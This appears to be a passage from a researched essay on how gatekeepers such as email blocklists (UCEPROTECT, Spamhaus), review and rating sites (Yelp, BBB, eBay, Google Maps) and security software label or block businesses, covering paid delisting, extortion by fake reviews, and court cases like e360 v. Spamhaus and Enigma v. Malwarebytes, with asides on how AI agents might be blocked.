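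UCEPROTECT, a list whose publishers keep their identities secret, has caused a longer dispute. It has three levels:

| Level | What it lists | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single address | Free after seven days without abuse, or sooner for a fee |
| 2 | A range of neighbouring addresses | When abuse from the range falls below a threshold |
| 3 | Every address on a provider's whole network | When the network's overall abuse score falls far enough |

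MxToolbox's *How do I get off UCEPROTECT* calls Level 3 "the ultimate guilt-by-association". UCEPROTECT told people listed at this level that they were not responsible for the listing, but had "chosen a provider not acting fast enough on abusers". An individual sender can't directly remove a Level 3 listing, but it can pay a related service to exempt its own address. In 2021 this cost from 25 Swiss francs for a month to 90 for two years.

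A little abuse can put a very large network on the list. In *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist*, a thread from 2016, a network engineer reported that his whole network was on Level 3 when about 0.2% of its addresses were on Level 1. He could pay roughly €500 or go a week without further incidents. Sucuri's *UCEPROTECT Scam* reports that UCEPROTECT listed 2,404,096 addresses belonging to one hosting company over 937 spam emails. If websites relied on such a list, an AI agent running on rented cloud servers could be blocked because of abuse from neighbouring addresses.

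The security firm Sucuri was on UCEPROTECT's list itself, so it had reason to be angry. It says UCEPROTECT accused one of its addresses of scanning or attacking other machines, although that address only receives connections. Someone may have forged the address, which is easy to do in a simple scan. Early removal from Level 1 cost 89 francs, about $100 at the time.

If an entry costs a business $500 a day in lost orders and expires free of charge in seven days, the business does better to pay any fee below $3,500 to be removed early than to wait. The most a business should pay is its daily loss multiplied by the days remaining, whether or not the listing was right. If the fee is $100 and the listing lasts seven days, any business losing more than about $14 a day has a reason to pay on the first day.

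A wrongly listed business may be willing to pay more for removal than a spammer, because it can expect the full seven days of benefit. UCEPROTECT warns that an address whose problem continues will probably be listed again, so a spammer who keeps sending spam gets only a short break.

The fee also gives the publisher less reason to be careful, because each wrong entry is a possible sale and fixing a faulty detector costs money. For illustration, if the users of one in a thousand of those 2.4 million Level 3 addresses each bought a month's exemption, the service would take in about 60,000 francs. This is not an estimate of what UCEPROTECT has earned. SORBS's charity rule weakened the profit motive because the money went elsewhere, but it put the same pressure on the listed party to pay.

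### The lists' defence

In March 2021, Kristijonas Bukauskas asked on a mailing list of RIPE, the community of European network operators, why a public tool run by RIPE's address registry displayed the UCEPROTECT blocklist (*UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*, 2021). Vittorio Bertola, who worked for an email software company, argued that listing whole providers on weak evidence and then asking for money "looks a lot like extortion". Esa Laitinen defended the list, writing that entries expired without payment once the abuse had stopped for seven days and that mail administrators could judge for themselves whether the list was useful.

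Laitinen had a point, because listings expire for free and nobody has to pay. But that is little help to a business that can't go a week without email, and such a business is the most likely to pay for early removal.

The next day, Bukauskas reported that he had opened UCEPROTECT's payment page to see how the exemption worked, then closed it without entering a card number. He said UCEPROTECT then listed his home address for "Payment attempts with invalid credit cards". Laitinen withdrew his defence. Bukauskas's report is one person's account, and no court has found that the alleged extortion took place.

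Blocklists in general are easier to defend than UCEPROTECT's. Listing a whole network puts pressure on hosting companies that would otherwise keep taking spammers' money. According to Palisade's *Email blocklist · UCEPROTECT-Network*, UCEPROTECT openly calls its Level 3 list a tool for hardliners and warns that it can harm innocent senders. Publishers also have reasons for secrecy. UCEPROTECT wrote that it moved after someone sent it a dead rat with the message "You are next!" A blocklist is an opinion that receivers are free to ignore, and American law gives wide immunity to those who filter.

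These arguments support publishing a list, and perhaps listing whole networks, but they don't support charging people to leave. UCEPROTECT justified the fee by saying that outside contractors handle early removals. Spamhaus covers costs differently. According to Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient*, users who exceed its free allowance can sign up for a commercial service. A publisher that depends on such customers loses money if its mistakes drive them away.

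### Eleven million dollars, then three

e360 Insight, an email marketing company near Chicago, sued Spamhaus in Illinois in 2006 for listing it as a spammer. It claimed defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, first objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending the case. CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal* blames "dreadful legal advice". The judge entered a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win without proving its case when the defendant doesn't contest it.

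The court awarded e360 $11,715,000 and issued an injunction. According to *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, the figure came from an affidavit by e360's owner, David Linhardt, who claimed $2,465,000 for three lost clients and $9,250,000 for business he had hoped to win. e360 later asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended, which would have cut off the list for everyone who used it, but the judge refused.

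Spamhaus appealed. According to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the appeals court let the default judgment stand but threw out the damages and the injunction, because an affidavit alone couldn't establish the loss with reasonable certainty.

After that, e360 only had to produce a reasonable estimate of its damages. It missed deadlines, and Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning. Its claim rose to $135 million, fell to $122 million just before trial and ended at $30 million in closing argument. The trial judge found Linhardt's figures unreliable and awarded $27,002, made up of $27,000 for one month's payments from three clients and $2 in nominal damages.

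In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the appeals court reduced the $27,000 award to three dollars, one for each claim. Judge Hamilton held for the court that damages should be measured by lost profit, but the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had given no evidence of its profit. Another judge, Richard Posner, had called the case "totally irresponsible litigation" at the hearing, as Venkat Balasubramani recounts in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*.

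Because Spamhaus defaulted, no court ever decided whether e360 belonged on the list, although Spamhaus (2011) celebrated the outcome as a victory over a spammer. Five years of litigation produced a huge award, made without a contest over the facts, and a tiny one. Neither award depended on whether the entry was accurate.

e360 wrecked its own case, so its failure says little about how an honest plaintiff would do. One of its difficulties would trouble anybody, though. Spamhaus gave its list away without recording who used it, and Hamilton thought it very unlikely that its staff knew how many of e360's emails had been blocked. Table Steaks, the restaurant on the terminated merchant list, could at least point to the banks that had turned it away. A sender, or the operator of an AI agent, may have no idea how many doors have closed.

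### What the engineers advised

Internet engineers publish their standards and advice in numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 6471, by Lewis and Sergeant, sets out good practice for blocklists. A publisher should:

- state its criteria for adding and removing entries, follow them, and keep a record of why it made each entry;
- let entries expire unless the reason for them persists;
- offer a private way to request removal from the blocklist, and reply within two days, or seven at the most;
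- never charge listed parties or require donations, even for faster handling.

Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) opened by advising mail administrators to avoid any list that charges for removal.

Lewis and Sergeant also recommend "no questions asked" removal for many automated lists. Anyone can have an address removed immediately, and if the abuse continues, the detector will soon list it again. Limits on repeated requests keep spammers from exploiting this. Innocent senders don't have to prove anything, and the publisher has very little work to do. The method would suit AI agents whose misbehaviour is quick to detect and does little damage, such as sending too many requests. It would be riskier for agents that make fraudulent purchases, because they could cause large losses before being listed again.

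RFC 6471 is only advice, and nobody enforces it. It emphasizes openness more than fairness. Some blocklist publishers have listed people for insulting them, and Lewis and Sergeant see nothing inherently wrong with such "spite listings" if the published criteria disclose them. They hold the mail administrator who chooses the list responsible for the consequences, and they don't call for an outside body to hear appeals.

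*An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (RFC 7070, Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) covers reputation services more generally and warns against confusing proof of identity with proof of good conduct. When email gained a way to verify a sender's domain, bad actors tended to adopt it faster than good ones, hoping that some receivers would trust any verified sender. A verified ID for an AI agent would show who is behind it and make it easier to keep a record of its behaviour, but wouldn't show that the agent was safe.

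Borenstein and Kucherawy also discuss bias, which can lead a service to rate a sender too generously and let in spam or malware, or to rate it too harshly and cause needless refusals. They suggest that clients might deal only with services that disclose something about how they calculate ratings. Like Lewis and Sergeant, they leave the client responsible for choosing a good service.

### When receivers drop a bad list

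Receivers have sometimes avoided bad blocklists. One engineer in the thread about SORBS said he knew of nobody who still used it, because of "the extortion thing". In the bounce messages that Li and colleagues studied, SORBS accounted for under 1% of domains and UCEPROTECT for about 1%, compared with about 90% for Spamhaus. Contabo told its hosting customers in *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?* that Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo didn't use the list. Losing users penalizes a blocklist because it can't stop any mail unless receivers consult it.

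It works only if receivers pay attention, and many don't. Lewis and Sergeant report that several publishers closed their lists by listing the entire internet, sometimes without warning, to force the remaining users to stop consulting them. Some administrators had evidently forgotten which lists they used. Others never chose, because their spam filter came with lists already selected. Staff at Denton's customer were asking for the missing invoices, and its administrator still did nothing for weeks.

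Senders may also pay to leave a list that hardly affects their mail. Monitoring services warn them that they are listed but don't show whether any important receiver uses the list. The engineer facing the €500 fee in 2016 believed that Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft used UCEPROTECT, but Contabo later told its customers that Yahoo and Hotmail did not. RIPE's registry couldn't settle the matter. Christian Teuschel (2021) said in *Blocklists on RIPEstat* that the list's users were hard to count, although feedback showed that some existed. The registry kept displaying the list for the time being and recruited seven experts to evaluate other lists to show beside it.

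A dominant list is harder to discipline. An administrator can drop UCEPROTECT and barely notice, but dropping Spamhaus could let in much more spam. Receivers will put up with a fair number of mistakes to avoid that, and those mistakes mostly hurt senders.

When an organisation's server refuses an email, the intended recipient is one of its own employees or customers, who will often complain if something important doesn't arrive. Websites lack this safeguard. If a shop's website turns away a harmless AI agent, the agent's user is outside the shop and may buy elsewhere instead of complaining.

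## Business ratings and online reviews

A business with a bad rating can still trade, but it loses customers, and a small firm that relies on strangers finding it online can lose many within days. Some raters sell services to the firms they rate, much as some email blocklists sell early removal. Some sellers have punished customers for honest criticism, and some outsiders have posted fake complaints and demanded money to take them down.

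### Yelp and the disappearing reviews

Yelp publishes users' reviews of local businesses and turns them into a rating of one to five stars. A business can't opt out. Yelp's software hides reviews it classifies as unreliable based on how established the reviewer is on the site, though they may reappear later. Yelp also sells advertising to the businesses it rates. *Boris Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (Berzon, 2014), the appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit over this arrangement, gives the price as $300 to $1,200 a month. Advertisers could keep competitors' ads off their pages and move a favourite review to the top.

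Four small businesses sued Yelp, alleging that it punished them for not advertising. Boris Levitt, who restored furniture, told a Yelp salesperson that he was doing well with 4.5 stars. Two days later, he said, several five-star reviews disappeared and his rating fell to 3.5. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said that within three days of declining to advertise she lost nine five-star reviews and her rating fell from five stars to three. When she asked why, someone at Yelp alledgedly told her that the company "tweaks" ratings and could help if she signed up. She signed up, and within days her rating rose to four stars.

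Coincidence could produce some stories like these, even though the timing looks damning. Suppose the software lowers a given business's rating in one week out of forty, and 10,000 businesses turn down a sales call. About 250 of them will see their rating fall within a week of saying no, even if the sales staff can't affect the reviews. An owner can't tell whether a drop is coincidence or retaliation. The salespeople's alleged statements would be stronger evidence, but the case ended before any court tested them.

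The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* in September 2014, finding no extortion even if Yelp had manipulated the reviews. According to a summary of the decision, someone who claims economic extortion must show either a pre-existing right to be free of the threatened harm or that the other side had no right to charge for what it was selling. The businesses could show neither, because they had no right to good reviews on Yelp's website and Yelp's advertising was a genuine service. The court called the alleged threat "at most, hard bargaining", in a passage that Mondaq quotes.

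The businesses also claimed that Yelp had written bad reviews itself, but the court held that they had not alleged enough facts to make this plausible. The court did not rule out other legal claims over the same conduct.

In one precedent the court relied on, a health insurer had refused to admit a pharmacy branch to its network unless the branch moved some of its business to the insurer's subsidiary. That was not extortion either, because the pharmacy had no right to be in the network. If a gatekeeper shut out an AI agent's operator until the operator bought the gatekeeper's other products, the operator would probably lose an extortion claim for the same reason and would have to try contract or competition law.

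The FTC took no action against Yelp, though it received 2,046 complaints about the company between 2008 and early March 2014 (Weiss, 2015, *FTC Takes No Action Against Yelp Following Year-Long Investigation Into Review System*). In January 2015 Yelp announced that the FTC had closed its second inquiry. The FTC declined to comment (Los Angeles Times, 2015, *Yelp says FTC has ended 2nd inquiry into its practices, software*), so the public did not learn what the inquiry had found.

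Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas tested the charge of favouritism in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), using Yelp's reviews of Boston restaurants. Yelp's software had hidden about 16% of the reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Luca and Zervas found no sign that the software favoured advertisers. This is good evidence against systematic favouritism by the software, but an average over thousands of restaurants can't rule out interference with a few pages.

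Nobody has proved that Yelp sold better ratings, but the suspicion persists, partly because the company can't easily disprove it to a business owner whose reviews have just disappeared. The good-practice guide for email blocklists advises publishers to record the reason for every entry. A ratings company that recorded the reason for every change, and kept its sales staff away from the records, could at least show a neutral third party what had happened.

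### An A-minus for $425

The Better Business Bureau (BBB) is a network of non-profit organisations that grade North American businesses from A+ to F. Businesses that meet the bureau's standards can also pay for accreditation. The Los Angeles branch was the largest in the network and covered four counties.

In November 2010 the ABC programme *20/20* reported that businesses in Los Angeles could get an A+ from the Better Business Bureau's local branch only if they paid. It showed the branch's marketers telling owners that their C grades could become A+ if they joined (Loeb & Loeb, 2013). Some business owners had also invented companies, including a sushi restaurant, and got them accredited. An anonymous blogger paid $425 to register a company named after Hamas, according to East Idaho News' *Better Business Bureau Gives Itself an 'F' in Los Angeles*. The branch charged the card and listed the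 company within twelve hours, with an A-minus. Some of the celebrity chef Wolfgang Puck's restaurants, which were not accredited, had relatively low grades.

The fake companies proved that the branch would accredit a business without checking that it existed. The broader accusation that it sold grades as a matter of policy rests on the bureau's own investigation and never went to trial. CBS News' *SoCal BBB Chapter Kicked Out For Pay-To-Play Scheme* reports that the investigation found higher ratings for businesses that paid. The national council gave more cautious grounds when it expelled the branch in March 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *BBB's pay racket in Los Angeles lasted for years* (2013) quotes the council as saying that the branch had failed for more than two years to resolve concerns about accreditation, reporting and the handling of complaints. According to LAist, the branch's chairman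 said the branch was resigning and denied that there were widespread problems.

Unlike Yelp, the bureau had a parent body that could take away the branch's name and logo. But the parent body was slow to act, expelling the branch four years after a *Los Angeles Times* columnist asked in early 2009 whether paying businesses got better grades. The branch then carried on under a new name, Business Consumer Alliance.

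Some of the favouritism was national policy. Until the broadcast, the bureau's grading formula gave accredited businesses extra points, so paying the fee could raise a business's grade anywhere in the country. The national organisation dropped those points in November 2010. It still gets most of its income from the businesses it accredits, so the conflict of interest is weaker but remains.

A body that certifies AI agents for a fee would have the same conflict. An auditor can check such a body cheaply with the blogger's test, by submitting an agent that ought to fail, paying the fee and seeing whether the body certifies it.

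### Sellers who hit back on eBay

Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in each eBay sale could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore retaliate against a buyer who complained by leaving a negative rating in return. This could harm the buyer's reputation as a seller, because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and a trader's overall score did not separate the two roles.

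Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. They were advising eBay at the time, under an agreement that let them publish the data. Their counts below cover sales in which both sides left a rating. A "problem" is a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating.

| Buyer's rating | Seller's rating | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 451,227 |
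| Problem | Problem | 4,924 |
| Problem | Positive | 3,239 |
| Positive | Problem | 357 |

The seller's rating was problematic in 60% of cases where the buyer's was too, but in fewer than one in 1,000 cases where the buyer's was positive.

A sale that goes badly may annoy both sides, so these counts alone don't prove retaliation. The order and timing of the ratings are stronger evidence. When both sides left problem ratings, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers' negative ratings came a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, but 2.98 days after a positive one. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

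Sellers also had a practical reason to retaliate. Since 2004, eBay had let buyers and sellers settle disputes by agreeing to withdraw their ratings of each other. A seller who answered a bad rating with another could offer to withdraw it in exchange, which made the buyer more likely to agree.

Unhappy buyers learned to say nothing, which made bad sellers look better than they were. Suppose a seller makes 1,000 sales and 100 of the buyers are unhappy. If 70% of all buyers leave honest ratings, 10% of the ratings are negative. If fear halves the share of unhappy buyers who leave ratings, the seller gets 630 positive ratings and 35 negative ones, so about 5% are negative.

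Bolton and colleagues compared two fixes. In the "blind" design, neither side could see the other's rating before giving its own. The other kept the old system and added detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give and which sellers could not answer.

Removing reciprocity altogether was risky because reciprocity also encouraged people to report good sales. Both sides left ratings 64% of the time, compared with the 49% expected if each had decided independently. If traders stopped returning positive ratings, bad experiences might be over-reported.

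The researchers tested the designs in a laboratory market, where they could set how much each item was worth to its buyer. eBay's records don't include those values, so they can't be used to measure how much of the possible gain from trade people achieved. The researchers found that changing how feedback flowed made reputations more accurate and led to more trust and more efficient trade. eBay chose the detailed seller ratings and introduced them in spring 2007.

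In May 2008 eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016) that buyers' detailed ratings of sellers then improved, especially for sellers who had been rated poorly, and that sellers did not leave the site in greater numbers. Poor sellers probably began treating buyers better because buyers could now complain without getting a bad rating in return. The evidence that the change worked is strong because it comes from a real market and covers how sellers behaved as well as what people wrote.

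The change hurt honest sellers, who could no longer use ratings to warn each other about buyers who didn't pay or who threatened a bad review to get a refund. Bolton and colleagues had heard of such threats before the change, but judged that cheating by buyers was a much smaller problem than cheating by sellers.

An operator that depends on a gatekeeper has reason to fear retaliation if it complains, as eBay buyers once did if they left negative feedback. A registry or regulator that collects reports of wrongful blocking will receive more of them if gatekeepers can't trace reports to the operators that made them.

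### Fake one-star reviews and the bill for removing them

Some people attack a business's ratings without having dealt with the business. In June 2025 Natalia Piper, a building contractor in Los Angeles, got a WhatsApp message from a Pakistani phone number saying that someone had ordered 20 negative reviews of her company, according to The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025). Her Google rating soon fell from 5 stars to 3.6. ConsumerAffairs' *Small businesses hit by global scam of fake negative Google reviews* reports that she made two payments totalling $250 before realising the demands would not stop.

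If a rating is a simple average, 20 one-star reviews would lower a business with 37 five-star reviews from 5 stars to about 3.6. The same 20 reviews would lower a business with 2,000 five-star reviews only to 4.96. This kind of Sybil attack, which uses fake customers, works best against businesses with few real reviews and little money to fight back.

At the end of October 2025, fake one-star reviews hit several well-known Philadelphia restaurants, including Provenance, which had been rated 4.8. Google removed the reviews hours after The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Google review scammers target some of Philly's top restaurants* (2025). Google could evidently act quickly, but a small-town business can't count on a newspaper to cover its case.

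About a week later, Google introduced a form for reporting such demands, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches New Maps Feature to Help Businesses Report Review-Based Extortion Attempts* (2025). Google concedes on its help page that its systems catch "most suspicious activity" and asks businesses to stay vigilant, Search Engine Roundtable's *New* reports. The Washington Times (2026) was still reporting on victims in January, and described an extortionist who calls himself "Dr. Shaan" and others who operate beyond the reach of American authorities. Samantaray, a Google product manager, writes in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that Google has since upgraded its systems to stop these attacks faster.

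eBay had closed off this kind of attack long before. When it launched its feedback system in 1996, any member could rate any other. By 2000 it accepted ratings only from the two parties to a sale, so a faker had to complete a transaction for each rating. Google Maps can't easily copy this, because it has no record of who hired a contractor. A system that rates AI agents often could, by accepting abuse reports only from sites whose logs show that the agent actually visited.

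### Copyright strikes as a threat

Formal complaints can be used the same way as fake reviews. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a platform avoids liability for its users' copyright infringements if it promptly takes material down when a copyright owner complains. YouTube also gives the user a "strike", and three strikes can end a channel.

YouTube sued Christopher Brady, alleging in its *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) that he had used false copyright claims to extort money from video creators. Tubefilter (2019) quotes messages, sent after a second strike, that offered to cancel both strikes for payment and threatened a third. Engadget (2019) reports that the targets were three Minecraft streamers and that the demands ranged from $150 to $300 by PayPal, or less in bitcoin.

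A user can dispute a false claim by filing a counter-notice, which must include their name and address so that the copyright owner can sue. The platform then normally waits 10 to 14 business days before restoring the video. One of the streamers filed a counter-notice, and within days someone made a false emergency call that sent police to the streamer's home. YouTube alleged that Brady appeared to be responsible, but had no proof.

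Brady settled in October 2019. He apologised, admitted to sending dozens of false takedown notices and agreed to pay $25,000, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF (2019)). Vondran Legal notes that he also accepted a permanent injunction and that the court never ruled on the merits, so the extortion remains an allegation.

Few victims could have done what YouTube did. The DMCA lets people sue over a knowingly false notice, but Techdirt's *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) calls that provision "effectively a dead letter" because such claims rarely succeed. Platforms also have little incentive to question complaints. Law professor Annemarie Bridy points out in Stanford CIS's *YouTube's copyright strikes have become a tool for extortion* that YouTube has more to lose from angry copyright owners than from angry users.

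YouTube removed the strikes Brady had caused after two of the streamers alerted it. But an accuser could still file a form with almost no effort, while the accused had to wait and reveal a home address to a hostile stranger. A gatekeeper that cut off an AI agent after three abuse reports without checking them first would create the same opportunity for abuse. It could reduce the danger by counting a report only after the operator has had time to reply and keeping the operator's contact details from the accuser.

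### US rules on fake reviews

The FTC's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists what it forbids:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews, whether flattering or hostile;
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative;
- reviews by a company's insiders that hide the connection;
- review sites that look independent but belong to a company they review;
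- suppressing reviews by intimidation, or showing only favourable ones as if they were representative;
- trading in fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy. If a court treated each fake review as a separate violation, the penalties for 20 reviews could exceed $1 million. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid customers from posting honest reviews.

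Enforcement of the FTC rule began slowly. The agency sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children grow taller. It had alleged, among other things, that employees posted fake reviews. In May the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over alleged five-star reviews for nonexistent local repair businesses. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) sets out those allegations, which are not findings.

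On 24 November the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, without admitting liability, to settle FTC allegations about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. The order bars the company from suppressing negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

The FTC has been more lenient with Rytr, which offered businesses an AI tool for generating reviews. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its 2024 settlement with the company, a step DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. A business that posts invented reviews still breaks the rule, even if an AI tool wrote them.

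The rule would have done little for most of the businesses described here. It covers the sale of fake negative reviews, but the FTC can't easily collect a penalty from an anonymous extortionist in another country, and the rule gives victims no right to sue. It also doesn't require Yelp or Google to explain why a review disappeared or to hear an appeal. It may not cover fake feedback that one AI agent leaves about another, because the text attached to the warning letters (FTC (2025)) concerns consumer reviews. The rule defines these as evaluations by consumers or people posing as consumers.

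## Malware labels and a paid advertising allowlist

Security software can do a business more damage than a bad rating, because it can stop customers from running a program they have already paid for. An ad blocker can likewise remove a publisher's ads from a page a reader has open. Users choose to install this software, but its maker decides what to block and may have its own interests. The security company Malwarebytes blocked a competitor's products. Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, charges large advertisers to let their ads through.

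### How a program becomes "potentially unwanted"

Security software checks files against records of known malware and rules about suspicious behaviour. A "potentially unwanted program", or PUP, is harder to define than a virus. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malwarebytes Wins Legal Tussle Against Alleged PUP-Maker* explains that people often download PUPs willingly, but only because they are linked to something else they want. For example, a free video player might come with a toolbar that changes the browser's search engine. To call the toolbar unwanted, a security company has to judge what users want, and each company writes its own criteria.

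The label can also disable the program. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* summarises Enigma Software Group's allegations about two of its programs, which Malwarebytes labelled in 2016. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes' scanner listed the programs as threats and quarantined them, so they could not run. A user could press "Restore" in the quarantine window, but the scanner would quarantine the program again at the next launch. People who already had Malwarebytes allegedly could not install Enigma's programs at all.

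The maker loses sales, and its existing customers may conclude that it sold them malware. Most of them can't check whether it did. People buy security software because they can't tell which programs are safe.

### The immunity in Section 230(c)(2)

American law makes these decisions hard to challenge. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, also protects blocking, under subsection (c)(2). In 1995, a New York court had ruled that an online service became responsible for any offensive content it missed if it filtered at all. Congress wanted companies to build filters, especially for parents, without that risk.

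The subsection has two parts:

- Part (A) covers action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material that the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable".
- Part (B) covers action taken to give others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material. It doesn't mention good faith.

A website that deletes a post relies on (A), and a company that sells a filter usually relies on (B). Both parts depend on what someone "considers" objectionable, so an honest mistake can be immune.

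Zango, an American company, offered free videos, games and music to people who agreed to see advertisements. In 2006 it paid $3 million to settle FTC charges that its software got onto computers without proper consent. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, blocked Zango's software, and Zango sued for trade libel, interference with its business and breach of Washington's consumer protection law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Dismisses Suit by Alleged Malware Vendor* (2007). The trial court ruled for Kaspersky and held that part (B) does not require good faith, as Internet Library reports.

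The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), decided two months after Zango went out of business. It held that a security company counts as a provider of an "interactive computer service" and can therefore claim the immunity. In response to the complaint that Kaspersky was overriding its customers' wishes, the court said that an unhappy customer could uninstall the software and buy another company's.

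Zango had waived the argument that its software was not objectionable, so the judges did not decide how much discretion a security company has. Judge Raymond Fisher warned in a separate opinion that an unlimited reading of "otherwise objectionable" would let a company block competitors, or block anyone "merely at its malicious whim".

Courts have applied the same immunity to spam filters. The marketing company e360, which won three dollars from Spamhaus, also sued the internet provider Comcast for blocking its emails and lost on this ground in 2008.

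### When the company applying the label is a competitor

Malwarebytes and Enigma had competed since 2008, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria for unwanted programs, and its scanner began flagging Enigma's SpyHunter and RegHunter. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the new criteria covered programs that Malwarebytes thought users did not like. Enigma sued two days after the change.

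In December 2016 Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes on the user's computer. Malwarebytes responded by labelling every address at enigmasoftware.com malicious. When an affiliate of Enigma released a new version of SpyHunter in 2018, Malwarebytes flagged it too. Enigma alleges that the affiliate asked Malwarebytes to explain and reconsider the decision, and that Malwarebytes did neither.

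Malwarebytes accuses Enigma of using "deceptive scare tactics" to sell subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor*. This kind of fraud does exist. A free scan reports alarming problems, and the paid version offers to fix them.

The case has gone back and forth between the courts:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Trial court | Dismissed the suit because Section 230(c)(2) protected Malwarebytes |
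| 2019 | Appeals court | Revived it, because the immunity does not cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons |
| 2020 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal |
| 2021 | Trial court | Dismissed the suit again, treating the labels as opinions |
| June 2023 | Appeals court | Revived most of it, because "malicious" and "threat" can be false statements of fact |
| June 2024 | Trial court | Refused to dismiss it a third time |

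In 2019 two of the three appeals judges relied on the policies Congress had written into the statute, which include preserving a competitive market and giving users control. They reasoned that people who buy a filter don't expect it to block useful programs to hurt a competitor. But they rejected Enigma's argument that "objectionable" covers only sexual or violent material, and thought that spam, malware and adware could qualify. Judge Rawlinson dissented because the statute has no exception for competitors. Tushnet (2020), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, also notes that the text contains no such exception. In the first version of its opinion, the court had gone further and said that blocking could not depend on who made the material, but the judges removed that passage three months later.

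The exception only removes the security company's immunity, so the maker of the labelled program must still prove that the labelling broke a law. It is also limited to competitors. In 2020 a trial court held that Malwarebytes remained immune from a suit by Asurvio, which made software for updating computer drivers, because the two companies did not compete. If a security company carelessly mislabels a harmless program, the program's maker therefore has less legal recourse than a competitor would.

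The 2023 ruling allowed Enigma to sue over the labels "malicious" and "threat" under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The court found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be false. A cautious security company therefore has reason to prefer the vaguer label, even though its scanner can quarantine the program under either one. The vaguer label gives the program's maker less to disprove, but doesn't make it easier to get the program running again.

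The trial court allowed the advertising claim to proceed in 2024 partly because the labels appeared during a free trial, next to an "Upgrade Now" button. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, objects that this reasoning could turn every threat the trial version finds into an advertisement. He expects security companies to stop flagging one another's products, even when the label is deserved. That would be a serious loss, because sellers of fake security software could also call themselves competitors to avoid being flagged. A plaintiff must still prove that the label is false, but a company may avoid applying a label it could defend in court if doing so might mean an eight-year lawsuit.

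When the June 2024 order let the suit go ahead, no court had yet decided whether Enigma's programs deserved their labels. The timing of the 2016 change is suspicious, though a company may tighten its criteria for good reasons and flag a competitor's programs along with others. Running the new criteria on Malwarebytes' own products and on a sample of programs from companies that don't compete with it would give better evidence. If the criteria flagged Enigma's programs but spared others that behaved the same way, an innocent explanation would be hard to believe.

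It is unclear how far Section 230(c)(2) would protect a company that blocks AI agents. The immunity covers restricting access to objectionable "material". A spam email fits that description, and a message posted by an agent may too. But a bot detector that stops an agent from buying a ticket keeps a visitor away from a site whose material nobody objects to.

### Google Safe Browsing and the Immich project

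A company can also mislabel a harmless site without hostile motive. Google's Safe Browsing service keeps lists of dangerous websites, which Chrome, Firefox and most other major browsers check. Google compiles the lists using algorithms and user feedback. *Safe Browsing site status* reports that the service examines billions of web addresses a day and finds thousands of newly unsafe sites. A visitor to a listed site sees a full-page red warning instead of the page. They can continue by opening the details and clicking a small link, but few people will.

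Google says it protects over five billion devices, so even a low error rate could hurt many site owners. As a hypothetical example, if Google listed 5,000 sites a day and 1% of them were harmless, it would wrongly list about 18,000 a year. Google acknowledges that it may misidentify a safe site. Until September 2023, its transparency report charted weekly warnings and how quickly owners cleaned up their sites, but neither measure shows how many warnings were wrong.

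An owner can ask for a review as follows:

1. The owner opens Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, which requires a Google account and proof of control over the domain.
2. Search Console gives the general type of problem and some sample pages, which may not be a complete list.
3. The owner fixes every affected page and requests a review. According to Google's *Security issues report*, a good request explains the problem, the steps taken to fix it and the outcome.
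4. Google reviews the site and emails the result.

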